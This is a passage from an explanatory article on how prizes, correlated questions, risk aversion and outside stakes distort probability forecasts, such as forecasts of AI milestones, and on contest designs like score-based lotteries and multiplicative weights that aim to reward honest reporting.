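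These examples come from a few successful contestants and don't show how common the practice is. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) used simulations to estimate how much a contestant could gain by distorting forecasts. In one simulation, a forecaster who knew the exact distribution each answer would be drawn from competed against 30 others on five questions with numerical answers. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% when distorting both the centre and the spread of one forecast, and 17.3% when distorting only the spread of two forecasts. The gain from distorting a single forecast was much smaller once a tournament had about ten questions.

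Their simulation of ten yes/no questions had four kinds of forecaster: skilled and honest, skilled but slightly exaggerating every forecast, skilled but moving their forecast nearest 50% to either 0 or 100% at random, and unskilled. Over 10,000 runs, the forecasters who gambled on one question reached the top five most often. The skilled, honest forecasters reached it least often, behind even the unskilled ones, whose large errors were sometimes lucky.

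Sempere and Lawsen therefore suggest remedies including larger question pools and a lottery in which better scores give better odds of winning. But the questions they simulated were independent. Contestants who bet on a shared driver don't have to choose which question to gamble on, since one guess about the pace of AI progress moves all their forecasts in the same direction.

### When the favourite hedges

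A prize can also encourage forecasters to report probabilities less extreme than their beliefs. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, analysed contests with many independent questions and found that a forecaster who is well ahead should do this. They compare it to a sports team slowing the game down to protect its lead.

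Suppose a forecaster has a 90% chance of picking the right answer to each of ten independent yes-or-no questions, while their only rival knows nothing and reports 50% every time. If the forecaster reports 90% for each answer they pick, they win when at least eight are right and tie when seven are. If they report 70% instead, they win with at least seven right and tie with six. Reporting 70% worsens their expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.13 per question, but it raises their chance of winning from 96% to 99% if ties are broken at random.

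The 70% is halfway between the forecaster's belief and the rival's report. Monroe and colleagues prove that this kind of hedging still raises the forecaster's chance of winning when the number of questions is very large, contrary to a common belief that long contests make everyone honest. The gain becomes tiny, since the favourite would almost certainly win anyway, but the reports remain distorted. Monroe and colleagues also show that two forecasters will be roughly honest if each thinks they have a real chance of winning and is sufficiently unsure about the outcomes and about the other's report.

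A forecaster of AI milestones is unlikely to be in the favourite's position unless they know how fast progress will be. If they are unsure of the pace, they can't build a safe lead over both the rivals who bet on fast progress and those who bet on slow progress.

### Aldous's tournament paradox

Even if every contestant reports honestly, the winner may not be among the best forecasters. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 independent questions. The true probabilities were 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, with ten questions at each value. Each contestant erred by a fixed amount, σ, on every question, randomly above or below the true probability. The values of σ ranged evenly from 0 for the best contestant to 0.3 for the worst.

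In head-to-head comparisons, a perfect forecaster beat one with an error of 0.1 in 87% of tournaments and one with an error of 0.3 in nearly all of them. But when all 300 contestants competed, the most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate, and the very best never won.

Aldous explains this with a tournament in which every true probability is 0.5. A perfect forecaster reports 0.5 on all 100 questions and scores exactly 25. A contestant who reports 0.4 or 0.6 at random has a worse expected score of 26, but with a standard deviation of about 1, so they have about a one in seven chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With ten such contestants, there is about a 77% chance that at least one does. The best forecasters all make almost the same forecasts and get almost the same score, so as a group they are only about as likely to produce the winner as one of them would be alone. The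 less accurate contestants make different errors, and in a large field some will happen to err towards the actual outcomes.

The result depends on how accurate the contestants are. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, with errors from 0.15 to 0.45, the better forecasters were again more likely to win, though by less than one might expect. The result also depends on contestants making independent errors. Aldous considers this unrealistic, because people who read the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction. When contestants make the same mistakes, there are fewer lucky outliers among them.

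One of his variations is closer to the AI case. Half of the contestants overestimated every probability, and the other half underestimated every probability. When the errors ranged from 0 to 0.3, a near-perfect forecaster tended to win if the mix of yeses and noes was close to what the true probabilities implied, but a biased one could win if the mix was lopsided. Very lopsided results are uncommon when questions are independent, but they are normal when the pace of AI progress drives all the answers. The prize will then usually go to someone with a bias in the right direction.

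### Choosing the top model on a benchmark

A developer who tests many AI models on past forecasting questions and keeps the one with the best score is running a winner-take-all contest, even if the models aren't trying to win. If some models happen to lean towards predicting fast progress and others towards predicting slow progress, the developer will select whichever lean matched what happened that year.

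Suppose the developer tests models that report 0.48, 0.2 and 0.9 on a long list of two-world questions. The best model will score about 0.09 after a fast year and 0.16 after a slow one, or 0.13 on average. If next year's pace is independent of the last, the selected model's expected score will be 0.37, as bad as that of forecasts recalibrated on a single batch. The honest model that the developer discarded has an expected score of 0.25. The top model's score probably overstates its ability because the developer chose it partly for its luck, which Paleka and colleagues call the winner's curse.

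Slightly biased forecasts are enough to displace the honest model from first place. If its two rivals report 0.43 and 0.53 on ten questions, the honest model comes first only when exactly five resolve yes, which happens less than 2% of the time. Choosing either rival does little harm, because their expected scores differ from the honest model's by only 0.0025. But when a developer tests a wider range of models, or repeatedly adjusts a model and keeps whichever version scores best, each round of selection can move the forecasts further towards the outcomes that occurred.

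There is no good evidence that current language models bet on a shared driver as a strategy. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether they do. They observe that models often give inconsistent answers to related questions, which would make it hard to maintain one assumption across a benchmark. Accidental selection is still possible, though, because a model's errors can vary widely from question to question yet be optimistic on average.

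Paleka and colleagues recommend testing models over several separate periods. The tests must differ in the date from which the model forecasts, as well as the dates on which the questions resolve, so that an event such as the November 2024 US presidential election is an open question in only one of them. If every test asks a model to forecast from September 2024, the election result may affect all of them, and a model that guessed it correctly will look good each time.

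### Does reputation restrain gambling?

A common reply is that forecasters care about more than one contest. Someone who bets on fast progress and loses badly will damage their reputation, so people who expect to keep forecasting for years should be honest. Whether this incentive works depends on how others judge them.

Over repeated contests, the honest forecaster does better if people add up scores than if they count wins. If the three entrants in the two-world contest meet every year and the pace is drawn again each time, the honest forecaster will win about one contest in twelve, and the two gamblers will share the rest. But the honest forecaster has about a 70% chance of the best total score over five years, and about an 85% chance over ten, because the gamblers' good years no longer make up for their bad ones.

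These figures assume that a new factor drives the outcomes each year. If rapid AI progress continues for five years, the five annual contests provide little more evidence of skill than one, and the person who always reports 0.9 may win them all. Contests on varied subjects are more informative. Aldous quotes research on the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters, who stayed highly accurate for two more years across hundreds of questions on many topics. If they had only been lucky, their accuracy would have fallen back towards the average, so this is evidence that the tournament had identified skill. Aldous still thinks that selecting top performers deserves scrutiny.

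Reputation can also distort forecasts in the other direction. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) compares economic forecasters who compete for a prize with forecasters who want clients to think them well informed. Suppose everyone expects a benchmark's best score to be 60%, but one forecaster's private research suggests 80%. If the shared expectation and the private research are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 70%. In a winner-take-all contest with many entrants, the forecaster gives more weight to the private research and reports a number above 70%, because fewer rivals will make forecasts that high.

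Concern for reputation can discourage wild bets, but it doesn't necessarily produce honest reports. A forecaster who expects the true figure to be about 70% would like clients to believe that their research said 70%, because clients know that good forecasters' research tends to land close to the truth. An honest forecaster whose research said 70% would forecast 65%, halfway back to the shared expectation. If clients assume honesty, the forecaster therefore reports 65% instead of 70%. Clients who understand this will stop taking the forecasts literally. In the resulting equilibrium, forecasts no longer lean towards the shared expectation, but they are less precise than honest ones.

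Ottaviani and Sørensen cite empirical results by Eric Zitzewitz that fit the contest theory better. He found that forecasters' errors were positively correlated with their forecasts. High forecasts tended to be too high and low ones too low, as we would expect if forecasters were exaggerating to stand out.

Reputation discourages gambling only if losses are as visible as wins. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that they are, because there are many contests on many platforms and forecasters can choose which results to publicise. A forecaster who reports 0.9 in five separate two-world contests, each with its own driver and the same two kinds of rival, has a 92% chance of winning at least one, compared with 33% for the honest forecaster.

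## Can a contest be designed to reward honesty on correlated questions?

A prize for the best total score gives forecasters an incentive to misreport, because a small change in one report can turn a certain loser into a likely winner. Contest designers have tried to remove this incentive by giving every entrant some chance of winning and making that chance depend smoothly on the entrant's score.

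Some randomness is unavoidable, because Witkowski and colleagues prove that honesty cannot be strictly the best strategy in every case if the reports and answers alone determine the winner. With m yes/no questions there are 2ᵐ possible sets of answers, and a forecaster's list of reports wins on some of them and loses on the rest. There are finitely many ways to divide the sets into wins and losses but infinitely many possible lists, so two different lists must win in exactly the same cases. A forecaster who believes the first list can submit the second without changing their chance of winning.

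### A lottery with odds that depend on scores

Witkowski and colleagues call their first design the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. On a single question with n entrants, each entrant wins with probability

(1/n) × (1 + average Brier score of the others − own Brier score)

Everyone starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises if they score better than the others and falls if they score worse. The chances always add up to 1. A forecaster's report affects their chance only through their own score, so honest reporting, which gives the best expected Brier score, also gives the best chance of winning. This holds even if the forecaster thinks the rivals know more, because the rivals' scores enter as a separate sum that the forecaster can't influence.

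In the one-question contest against rivals who report 0.1 and 0.9, a forecaster who honestly reports 0.5 can never win under the usual rule. Under ELF, the forecaster wins 39% of the time by reporting 0.5 and 32% of the time by reporting 0.95.

Subtracting the others' scores is essential. If organisers instead divided each score by the sum of all the scores, the divisor would depend on the answer, so, as with skill scores, honesty would no longer be the best strategy.

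With several questions, ELF averages each entrant's chances over the questions and holds one draw. This is equivalent to picking one question at random and running the lottery on that question alone. An entrant's expected chance of winning is the average of their expected chances on each question, however closely the questions are correlated, so honesty remains strictly the best strategy.

ELF often gives the prize to someone other than the most accurate forecaster. With n entrants, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so in a contest with 100 entrants a perfect forecaster wins at most 2% of the time, no matter how many questions there are. Organisers could also ask for a joint forecast and run a single lottery on it, but the 2/n limit would still apply. For one question and two entrants, Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no other contest that rewards honesty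 picks the more accurate forecaster more often than ELF does.

### One point per question

Their second design runs a separate lottery on each question, with the same odds as before. The winner of each lottery gets a point, and the entrant with the most points wins the prize. Witkowski and colleagues call this version I-ELF, where the I stands for "independent", but later papers often call it ELF. If the questions are independent, the most accurate forecaster has the best chance of winning each point, and the probability that they win the contest approaches 1 as the number of questions grows.

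The honesty guarantee now needs an assumption that Witkowski and colleagues call belief independence. The forecaster must believe that the answer and the rivals' reports on one question carry no information about the answers and reports on the other questions. Under that assumption, increasing the chance of winning one point can only improve the chance of winning the contest, so the forecaster can treat each question separately.

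A shared driver breaks the assumption. Suppose three questions will all get the same answer, a forecaster believes yes has probability 0.5, and the only rival reports 0.9 on all three. With honest reports, the forecaster's chance of each point is 38% if the answers are yes and 78% if they are no. The third point decides the contest only if the first two are split, which happens 47% of the time after a yes and 34% after a no. The forecaster should therefore give more weight to yes when reporting on the third question. If they report honestly on the first two, their best report on the third is

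0.47 / (0.47 + 0.34) = 0.58

More questions make the distortion worse. With 101 questions that all get the same answer, a forecaster who reports honestly wins about 50% of the time, because they almost always win when the answer is no and almost never when it is yes. The best single probability to report on every question is about 0.80, which wins 67% of the time. If the questions were independent, the best report would be 0.5 on each.

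Even with independent questions, the point system is slow to identify the best forecaster. A perfect forecaster facing 99 rivals who are always certain and always wrong can expect only one point after 50 questions, while the luckiest rival will usually have two or three.

### Multiplicative weights

Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, propose a single draw based on total scores. They borrow it from an algorithm called multiplicative weights, which machine-learning researchers use to choose among competing sources of advice. Each entrant wins with probability proportional to

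exp(η × total score)

where the score on each question is 1 minus the Brier score and η (eta) is a positive number that the organisers choose. If one entrant's total Brier score is lower than another's by D, that entrant is exp(ηD) times as likely to win. At η = 0 the contest would be a uniform lottery, and as η grows it turns into the usual contest in which the best total wins.

A small η makes nearly honest reports best because exp(ηs) is close to 1 + ηs when ηs is small. One question then changes a forecaster's chance of winning almost in proportion to their score on it, and the Brier score is proper. To see how large the remaining error can be, let w₁ be the rate at which a slightly better score would raise the forecaster's chance of winning if the answer is yes, and w₀ the same rate if it is no. A forecaster who believes q does best to report

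q·w₁ / (q·w₁ + (1 − q)·w₀)

This equals q if the two rates are equal. The formula also gave the 0.58 in the point contest, where the rates were the chances that a point would be decisive. Under multiplicative weights, the rate is ηπ(1 − π), where π is the forecaster's chance of winning. Changing one answer changes each forecaster's total score by at most 1, so w₁ and w₀ differ by at most a factor of exp(3η), which is close to 1 for small η.

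Frongillo and colleagues use this to prove that when questions are independent and η is below 1/4, any report more than 4η from the forecaster's belief is worse than some closer report, whatever the rivals do. Forecasters therefore don't need to guess their rivals' reports.

In the one-question contest against reports of 0.1 and 0.9, the honest report of 0.5 has a 35% chance of winning when η is 1, and a report of 0.95 has a 32% chance. When η is 20, the honest report wins less than 1% of the time, while the exaggerated one wins 27% of the time.

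But a small η also makes the draw less sensitive to skill, so the contest needs more questions to favour the better forecasters reliably. The organisers choose a tolerance, ε, and accept any winner whose error (the average squared distance from the true marginal probabilities) is within ε of the best entrant's. They also choose δ, the largest acceptable chance that the winner's error falls outside that tolerance. The table shows how many independent questions are enough for 100 entrants with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, according to bounds in the 2021 paper.

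| Contest | Sufficient number of questions |
|---|---|
| Best total wins, if everyone somehow reports honestly | 1,500 |
| Multiplicative weights, with η = ε/40 | 166,000 |
| One point per question | 444,000 |

The number grows logarithmically with the number of entrants for multiplicative weights and the usual contest, but slightly faster than linearly for the point contest.

### How much correlation can the contest tolerate?

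These numbers assume independent questions. In their later work on correlated events, published in 2025, Frongillo and colleagues extend the analysis of multiplicative weights to questions that are strongly linked in small groups and only weakly linked otherwise. They call this (b, c)-block correlation. For each question t, there must be a set Bₜ of at most b questions, including t itself, such that the answers to all the questions outside Bₜ would change the probability of a yes on t by less than c:

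|P(xₜ = 1 | all answers outside Bₜ) − P(xₜ = 1)| < c

The dependence inside the set can be arbitrarily strong. The sets may overlap, and question A can belong to question B's set without B belonging to A's. Independent questions satisfy the condition with b = 1 and any c above 0.

Four simple cases show what the condition allows.

- **One event.** A single answer says little about who is the better forecaster, and under the usual rule it rewards exaggeration.
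- **Perfectly correlated events.** If all m questions get the same answer, any question left out of Bₜ would reveal the answer to t and move its probability by at least 1/2. The set must therefore contain all m questions.
- **Separate blocks.** If the questions come in independent groups of b, the condition holds with c as small as we like, and a long enough list is informative.
- **Random bias.** When every question has the same probability, either 1/4 or 3/4, a modest number of answers reveals which. This moves the probability of every remaining question by about 1/4 from its marginal value of 1/2, so c can't be smaller than that unless b is close to m.

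Frongillo and colleagues considered using entropy, a standard measure of randomness, to describe how much information a set of questions provides. But entropy can't distinguish the last two cases, because a long list with a random bias has high entropy even though forecasters mostly differ on one hidden fact.

Both parameters affect honesty. The answers in a block can move together, so they can change a total score by up to b instead of 1, and the rates w₁ and w₀ can differ by more. The answers outside the block can shift the forecaster's belief by up to c. For η below 1/(3b), Frongillo and colleagues prove that sensible reports stay within

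(3b + 1)η + c

of the forecaster's beliefs. This requires every entrant to believe that the questions have block correlation with the same b and c. An entrant who wrongly thinks that all the answers will move together is not covered.

### How many correlated questions are enough?

With η = ε/(80b) and c = ε/20, the contest picks a winner within ε of the best entrant with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of questions is at least

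400b² ln(8n/δ) / ε²

The true probabilities must also satisfy the block condition. For 100 forecasters, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 390,000 questions when b = 1 and 25 times as many, or about 9.7 million, when b = 5.

The tolerance of 0.1 is also generous. In the two-world example, the honest forecaster reports 0.48. The forecaster who reports 0.2 on every question has an error of 0.078 and would also count as an acceptable winner. Halving the tolerance to exclude that forecaster would require four times as many questions.

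A contest with 50 questions is far below these numbers. At b = 1 the prescribed η is 0.00125, so an entrant who is certain and right on all 50 questions is only exp(0.0625) = 1.06 times as likely to win as one who is certain and wrong on all of them. With 100 entrants, the draw is almost a uniform lottery, and everyone's chance of winning is close to 1%.

Raising η doesn't solve the problem. At η = 0.05, the guarantee for independent questions allows reports to differ from beliefs by up to 0.2. An entrant whose average Brier score is 0.1 better than everyone else's would still win only 1.3% of the time.

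Frongillo and colleagues show that the number given by the formula is sufficient, but not that it is necessary, and it is probably pessimistic. When each block consists of identical questions, there are m/b independent observations, so the requirement should grow roughly in proportion to b, but the bound grows with b². Frongillo and colleagues suggest US congressional races as a natural example, with each state as a block. California has 52 House seats, so the bound would call for about a billion races. They leave open whether some contests work well under kinds of dependence that the block condition excludes. Fifty questions are also far short of the 1,500 that a similar bound calls for under the top-score rule when everyone is honest and the questions are independent.

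### When one driver affects every question

For AI forecasts, the limit on c matters more than the number of questions. At a tolerance of 0.1, c must be 0.005, so the answers outside a question's block must move its probability by less than half a percentage point. In the random-bias case they move it by about 25 points. Since c is ε/20, allowing for that would require a tolerance of 5, but no two forecasters' errors can differ by more than 1. In a long two-world list, other answers can move a probability of 0.48 to nearly 0.9, so c would have to be about 0.42. The honesty guarantee would then permit reports anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.90.

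A cleverer contest can't get around this, as Witkowski and colleagues show with two forecasters who report 0.4 and 0.6 on m questions that all get the same answer. One of them is exactly right, but the organisers don't know which. They see either all noes or all yeses. Suppose their rule picks the forecaster at 0.4 with probability u after all noes and v after all yeses. The rule's chance of picking correctly is

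0.6u + 0.4v if the true probability is 0.4

0.4(1 − u) + 0.6(1 − v) if the true probability is 0.6

The two chances add up to 1 + 0.2(u − v), which is at most 1.2, so they can't both exceed 60%. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of questions or assume strategic behaviour, so the limit would remain even if both forecasters were sure to be honest.

The same argument applies when a shared driver doesn't fully determine the answers. Suppose two forecasters agree about what would happen in the fast and slow worlds, but one gives the fast world a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. They report 0.48 and 0.62 on every question. A long list of answers can show which world occurred, but it provides no further evidence of how likely that world was. The organisers are again judging a 40% forecast against a 60% forecast from one event, and no rule can guarantee them better than a 60% chance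 of choosing correctly.

Organisers can still get honest reports in this situation. Any list of m questions satisfies the block condition if every block contains the whole list, so under multiplicative weights reports stay within about (3m + 1)η of beliefs. For 50 questions and a maximum distortion of 0.05, η must be about 0.0003, which makes the best possible entrant less than 2% more likely to win than the worst possible one. ELF's single draw gives exact honesty, but in a large field it too does little to favour better forecasters.

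The next table applies these rules to the three entrants in the ten-question two-world contest, all with the same reports as before.

| Rule | Reports 0.48 (honest) | Reports 0.2 | Reports 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best total wins | 8% | 53% | 40% |
| Multiplicative weights, η = 1 | 26% | 40% | 34% |
| Multiplicative weights, η = 0.1 | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| ELF, single draw | 38% | 34% | 29% |

As the rules become more like a lottery, the honest forecaster changes from a very unlikely winner to a slight favourite. With a hundred questions, the odds under ELF would stay the same, but multiplicative weights with η = 0.1 would again favour the two gamblers, with odds close to those in the second row. Organisers who add questions must therefore reduce η.

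It is also debatable who the best forecaster is. In the random-bias case, Frongillo and colleagues treat 1/2 as the correct report because they assume nobody could have known the bias in advance. If there was evidence about it, a forecaster who reported 3/4 may have understood that evidence better than everyone else. Someone who reported 0.9 before a fast year may also have had good reasons to expect rapid AI progress, and nobody can tell that person from a lucky gambler using the year's answers alone.

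Organisers can reduce the problem by letting forecasters revise their remaining forecasts after each question resolves. The 2021 paper also analyses multiplicative weights in this sequential form, and Frongillo and colleagues note that the method's guarantees still hold for correlated questions if accuracy is defined as closeness to the updated probabilities. Once the early answers reveal the pace of progress, the later questions test what each forecaster knows about the individual milestones.

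## How do risk aversion and the form of payment change reports?

Organisers who don't need a single winner can pay every forecaster by score. For example, each forecaster could earn a fixed sum multiplied by 1 minus their average Brier score. Nobody then gains by beating anyone else, and honest reports give the highest expected payment however strongly the questions are correlated. But many people are risk averse, meaning they will accept a lower average payment if it varies less. Risk aversion moves their reports towards one half, unlike prizes, which encourage reports closer to 0 and 1.

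A report of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the answer, so it always earns 75% of the sum. Someone who believes the probability is 0.9 and reports it earns 99% after a yes and 19% after a no. If they report 0.79 instead, they earn 96% after a yes and 38% after a no. Their average payment falls only from 91% to 90%, and they earn twice as much after a no.

### The best report for a risk-averse forecaster

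We can estimate this pull with a mean–variance approximation, in which a forecaster values an uncertain payment at its mean minus a/2 times its variance. Here a measures risk aversion, with the full sum as the unit of money. A forecaster with a = 2 is strongly risk averse, since they value an even chance of the full sum or nothing at only a quarter of the sum.

Suppose n questions each have probability p, every pair of answers has correlation ρ, and the forecaster gives the same report r to all of them. If a fraction f resolve yes, the average Brier score is r² + f(1 − 2r), so the only random part of the payment is f. With V = p(1 − p) and k = (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, the payment has

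mean 1 − (r − p)² − V and variance (1 − 2r)²Vk

The mean minus a/2 times the variance is highest where its slope in r is zero:

−2(r − p) + 2aVk(1 − 2r) = 0

r = (p + aVk) / (1 + 2aVk)

This is a weighted average of the belief p (weight 1) and one half (weight 2aVk). The factor k is 1 divided by the effective number of outcomes, so the weight on one half falls only as that number grows. The table gives the best report for a forecaster whose belief is 0.9 and who has a = 2. In the last two columns, the organisers pay the full sum for each question, so the total payment grows with the number of questions.

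| Questions | Fixed total, independent | Fixed total, correlation 0.3 | Fixed pay per question, independent | Fixed pay per question, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| 10 | 0.886 | 0.853 | 0.794 | 0.672 |
| 50 | 0.897 | 0.859 | 0.794 | 0.560 |

Spreading a fixed budget over more questions makes a risk-averse forecaster report more honestly, because good and bad luck on independent questions largely cancel. At a correlation of 0.3, the improvement stops at 0.861, because even infinitely many questions spread risk only as well as 3.3 independent ones. If organisers increase the budget as they add questions, independent questions no longer improve honesty, and correlated questions reduce it because a growing sum depends on one shared factor.

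In this approximation, cutting the budget to a tenth reduces the distortion as much as spreading it over ten independent questions. This does not always hold. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, prove that risk aversion pulls reports towards one half under every proper rule that pays the same for a report of 0.5 whichever answer is correct. But the effect of smaller payments depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how much someone dislikes gambling a given share of their income. Smaller payments make reports more honest if relative risk aversion rises with income, change nothing if it is constant, and make the distortion worse if it falls.

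### Hedging one question with another

The formula assumes that the forecaster has the same belief about every question. When beliefs differ, a risk-averse forecaster can use one question to insure against losses on others. Suppose they believe nine milestones each have a 0.9 chance, with a correlation of 0.3 between them, and a tenth, harder milestone has a 0.5 chance and can happen only if the other nine do. If the tenth question were the only one, they would honestly report 0.5, because risk aversion doesn't change the best report when the belief is 0.5. As part of the batch, the best report is about 0.44 (again with a = 2 and a fixed total). If progress is slow, the forecaster does badly on the first nine questions, and the lower report on the tenth recovers a little of the loss.

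Organisers can reduce the pull by mixing milestones that forecasters consider likely with ones they consider unlikely. A fast year then improves a forecaster's scores on the first group and worsens them on the second. With 50 questions and a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, a forecaster who believes 0.7 on all of them does best to report 0.66. If they believe 0.7 on half and 0.3 on the other half, their best reports are 0.698 and 0.302, slightly closer to their beliefs than if the questions were independent. Organisers can't get this effect by rewording "will a system reach 90%?" as "will every system fall short of 90%?", because a forecaster gets the same score for reporting 0.7 on the first wording as for reporting 0.3 on the second.

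### Shares, jobs and side bets

Forecasters may also have money at stake outside the forecasting scheme. A researcher at an AI laboratory may own shares that rise when AI systems improve, while a translator may expect to lose work. Each can use a forecast as insurance by shifting the reported probabilities so that the scheme pays more when their other income is lower.

Suppose there is one question, and a yes also brings the forecaster an outside gain of s, measured as a multiple of the full forecasting sum. The same steps as before give

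r = (p + aV(1 − s)) / (1 + 2aV)

With p = 0.9 and a = 2, the best report is 0.79 for a forecaster with no stake. If a yes brings an outside gain as large as the full sum, as it might for the shareholder, the best report falls to 0.66. The shareholder understates the chance of progress so that the forecast pays more if the shares do badly. If a yes brings an equally large loss, as it might for the translator, the best report is 0.93, which overstates the chance.

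Shrinking the forecasting budget doesn't solve this problem. When organisers cut the sum to a tenth, a falls from 2 to 0.2, but the same shares are now worth ten times the sum. The best report is 0.71, and with further cuts it approaches 0.72 rather than 0.9. Adding questions doesn't help either if the stake depends on the driver they share. In the two-world example, someone who is 90% sure of the fast world believes 0.83 on each question. On a list of 50, risk aversion alone lowers their best report to 0.78. If they also own shares that gain the full sum in the fast world, it falls to 0.67 and stays there on a longer list.

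A forecaster who can bet on the same event may report the market price instead of their belief. Suppose a prediction market sells contracts for 25 cents that pay $1 if a milestone is reached, and a risk-averse forecaster who thinks the milestone is likelier than that has bought some. If they were reporting 0.4 under the Brier score, they could lower the report slightly and buy a few more contracts. If the milestone is missed, the gain from the lower report covers the loss on the extra contracts, and if it is reached, the extra contracts earn more than the lower report loses. Similarly, raising the report and selling some contracts improves on any report below 0.25. The forecaster therefore reports 0.25 and expresses their view through the size of the bet. Armantier and Treich prove that this happens over a range of beliefs, so within that range the forecast is just the market price.

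### How people behaved in experiments

In 2009 Armantier and Treich tested these predictions on 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. Each subject faced 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, with known probabilities from 3% to 90%. For each event they picked one of 149 pairs of payments, each corresponding to a probability report under the Brier score. The experimenters then drew one event at random and paid subjects for that event. In the standard version, a subject could earn at most 4,000 CFA francs, about $9.

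Subjects overstated low probabilities and understated high ones, as theory predicts for risk-averse people. When the experimenters multiplied the payments by ten, making the top payment slightly more than a graduate's average monthly starting salary, the reports moved further towards one half. This fits relative risk aversion that increases with income.

Risk aversion can't explain all of the distortion, though. Subjects distorted their reports more when the probabilities were harder to calculate, such as the chance that the two dice would total between 2 and 6. Under standard expected-utility theory, events with the same probability should have received the same reports.

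In other versions, a subject received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened. Subjects lowered their reports, especially for likely events, and lowered them further with the larger bonus, but by less than the theory predicted. Subjects who could place side bets also hedged only partly. With a bet that returned four times the stake, anyone betting part of their money should in theory report 25%. Reports instead crossed the true probabilities at slightly above 40%, and they rose with the true probability across the range where they should have been flat.

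Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, studied hedging in a common type of economics experiment, which pays people both for playing a game and for predicting how others will play. A player who does well only if their partner cooperates can insure themselves by predicting that the partner won't. Blanco and colleagues compared this design with one that removes the opportunity to hedge, and concluded that hedging is not a major problem unless the opportunity is very prominent. When the opportunity was obvious and the incentive strong, many subjects hedged. Some also expected others to hedge and changed their own play in response.

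Armantier and Treich worry more about forecasts outside the laboratory, where forecasters' stakes in the outcome are often far larger than the payment for forecasting and organisers usually can't observe those stakes. A large stake moves the forecaster's best report far from their honest one, but they gain little by misreporting if the forecasting payment is small. In the example with shares worth ten times the forecasting sum, a forecaster who reports the optimal 0.71 instead of an honest 0.9 gains the equivalent of only about 4% of that sum. An AI researcher is unlikely to work this out for a payment of a few hundred dollars, although they may still shade their forecasts for other reasons, such as loyalty to an employer.

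### Paying for one question drawn at random

If organisers draw one question after all the forecasts are in and pay only for that one, a forecaster who maximises expected utility can treat each question separately. Correlation between the answers stops mattering because there is no other payment to offset a loss. The forecaster who lowered the report on the tenth milestone to 0.44 would go back to reporting 0.5. Blanco and colleagues use the same idea when they pay each subject for either the game or the prediction, but not both.

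The random draw also removes the benefit of averaging. The whole payment depends on a single answer, so the forecaster who believes 0.9 reports 0.79 however long the list is. The same forecaster reports 0.86 when organisers pay for the average of 50 questions at a correlation of 0.3. Armantier and Treich's subjects distorted their reports even though they knew only one event would count. The draw doesn't remove hedging against outside stakes either, because organisers can't include a forecaster's shares or job in it.

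### Paying in lottery tickets

Another remedy is to have the score determine the chance of winning a fixed prize. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, propose paying the prize whenever the forecaster's error is smaller than a randomly drawn number. If the error is the Brier score and the number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of winning is 1 minus the Brier score. A report of 0.8 then wins 96% of the time if the answer is yes and 36% of the time if it is no.

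With only two possible payments, anyone who wants the prize should maximise their overall chance of winning it. Honest reporting does that, whatever their attitude to risk. For a batch of questions, organisers can set the chance of winning at 1 minus the average Brier score. Correlation between the questions doesn't affect the overall chance, so in theory forecasters also have no reason to hedge between them.

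Hossain and Okui found that subjects' reports were closer to the true probabilities under this rule than under ordinary payment by Brier score. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, confirmed the result in an experiment where each subject faced only one of the two rules.

A comparison with the older rule doesn't show that people report honestly under the new one. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested honesty by telling participants the chance, such as 80%, that the experimenters would pick a red urn rather than a blue one. Participants then reported the chance that the urn was red, with an $8 prize at stake under the lottery rule. All of them read that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. One group of 60 also saw, for any report they considered, their exact chance of winning if the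 urn was red and if it was blue, while another group of 60 did not.

| | Saw the exact chances | Did not see them |
|---|---|---|
| False reports, all questions | 41.5% | 21.7% |
| False reports when the true chance was 50% | 24.6% | 23.7% |
| False reports when it was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80% | 52.8% | 20.3% |

Showing participants the incentives nearly doubled the rate of false reports, and most of the additional false reports shifted towards one half. In another group, participants learned their chances only after each round, and their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

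Risk aversion doesn't seem to cause the false reports. Participants' choices between gambles and sure payments did not predict who would misreport, either under the lottery rule or when Danz and colleagues repeated the comparison with payment by Brier score. The false reports more likely come from how participants see the trade-off. Someone who knows that red has an 80% chance and reports 0.7 instead of 0.8 gives up 5 percentage points of winning chance if the urn is red and gains 15 if it is blue. This lowers their overall chance of winning by only 1 point, from 84% to 83%. False reports fell to 32.5% when participants had a calculator that worked out the overall chance, so part of the problem was probably that they failed to combine the two chances.

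Danz and colleagues also dropped the forecasting question and had 162 people choose directly among the pairs of winning chances. The red chance had a 20% or 30% probability of counting, and most people did not pick the pair with the best overall chance of winning. Their later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), concludes that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage honest reports.

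Such distortions can hide real disagreements. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study in which men were more confident than women of winning an arithmetic tournament. Among participants who did not see the exact incentives, men rated their chance of winning 15 percentage points higher than women with similar results did. Among participants who saw the incentives, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. Forecasters who expect fast AI progress and those who expect slow progress could similarly appear to disagree less than they do.

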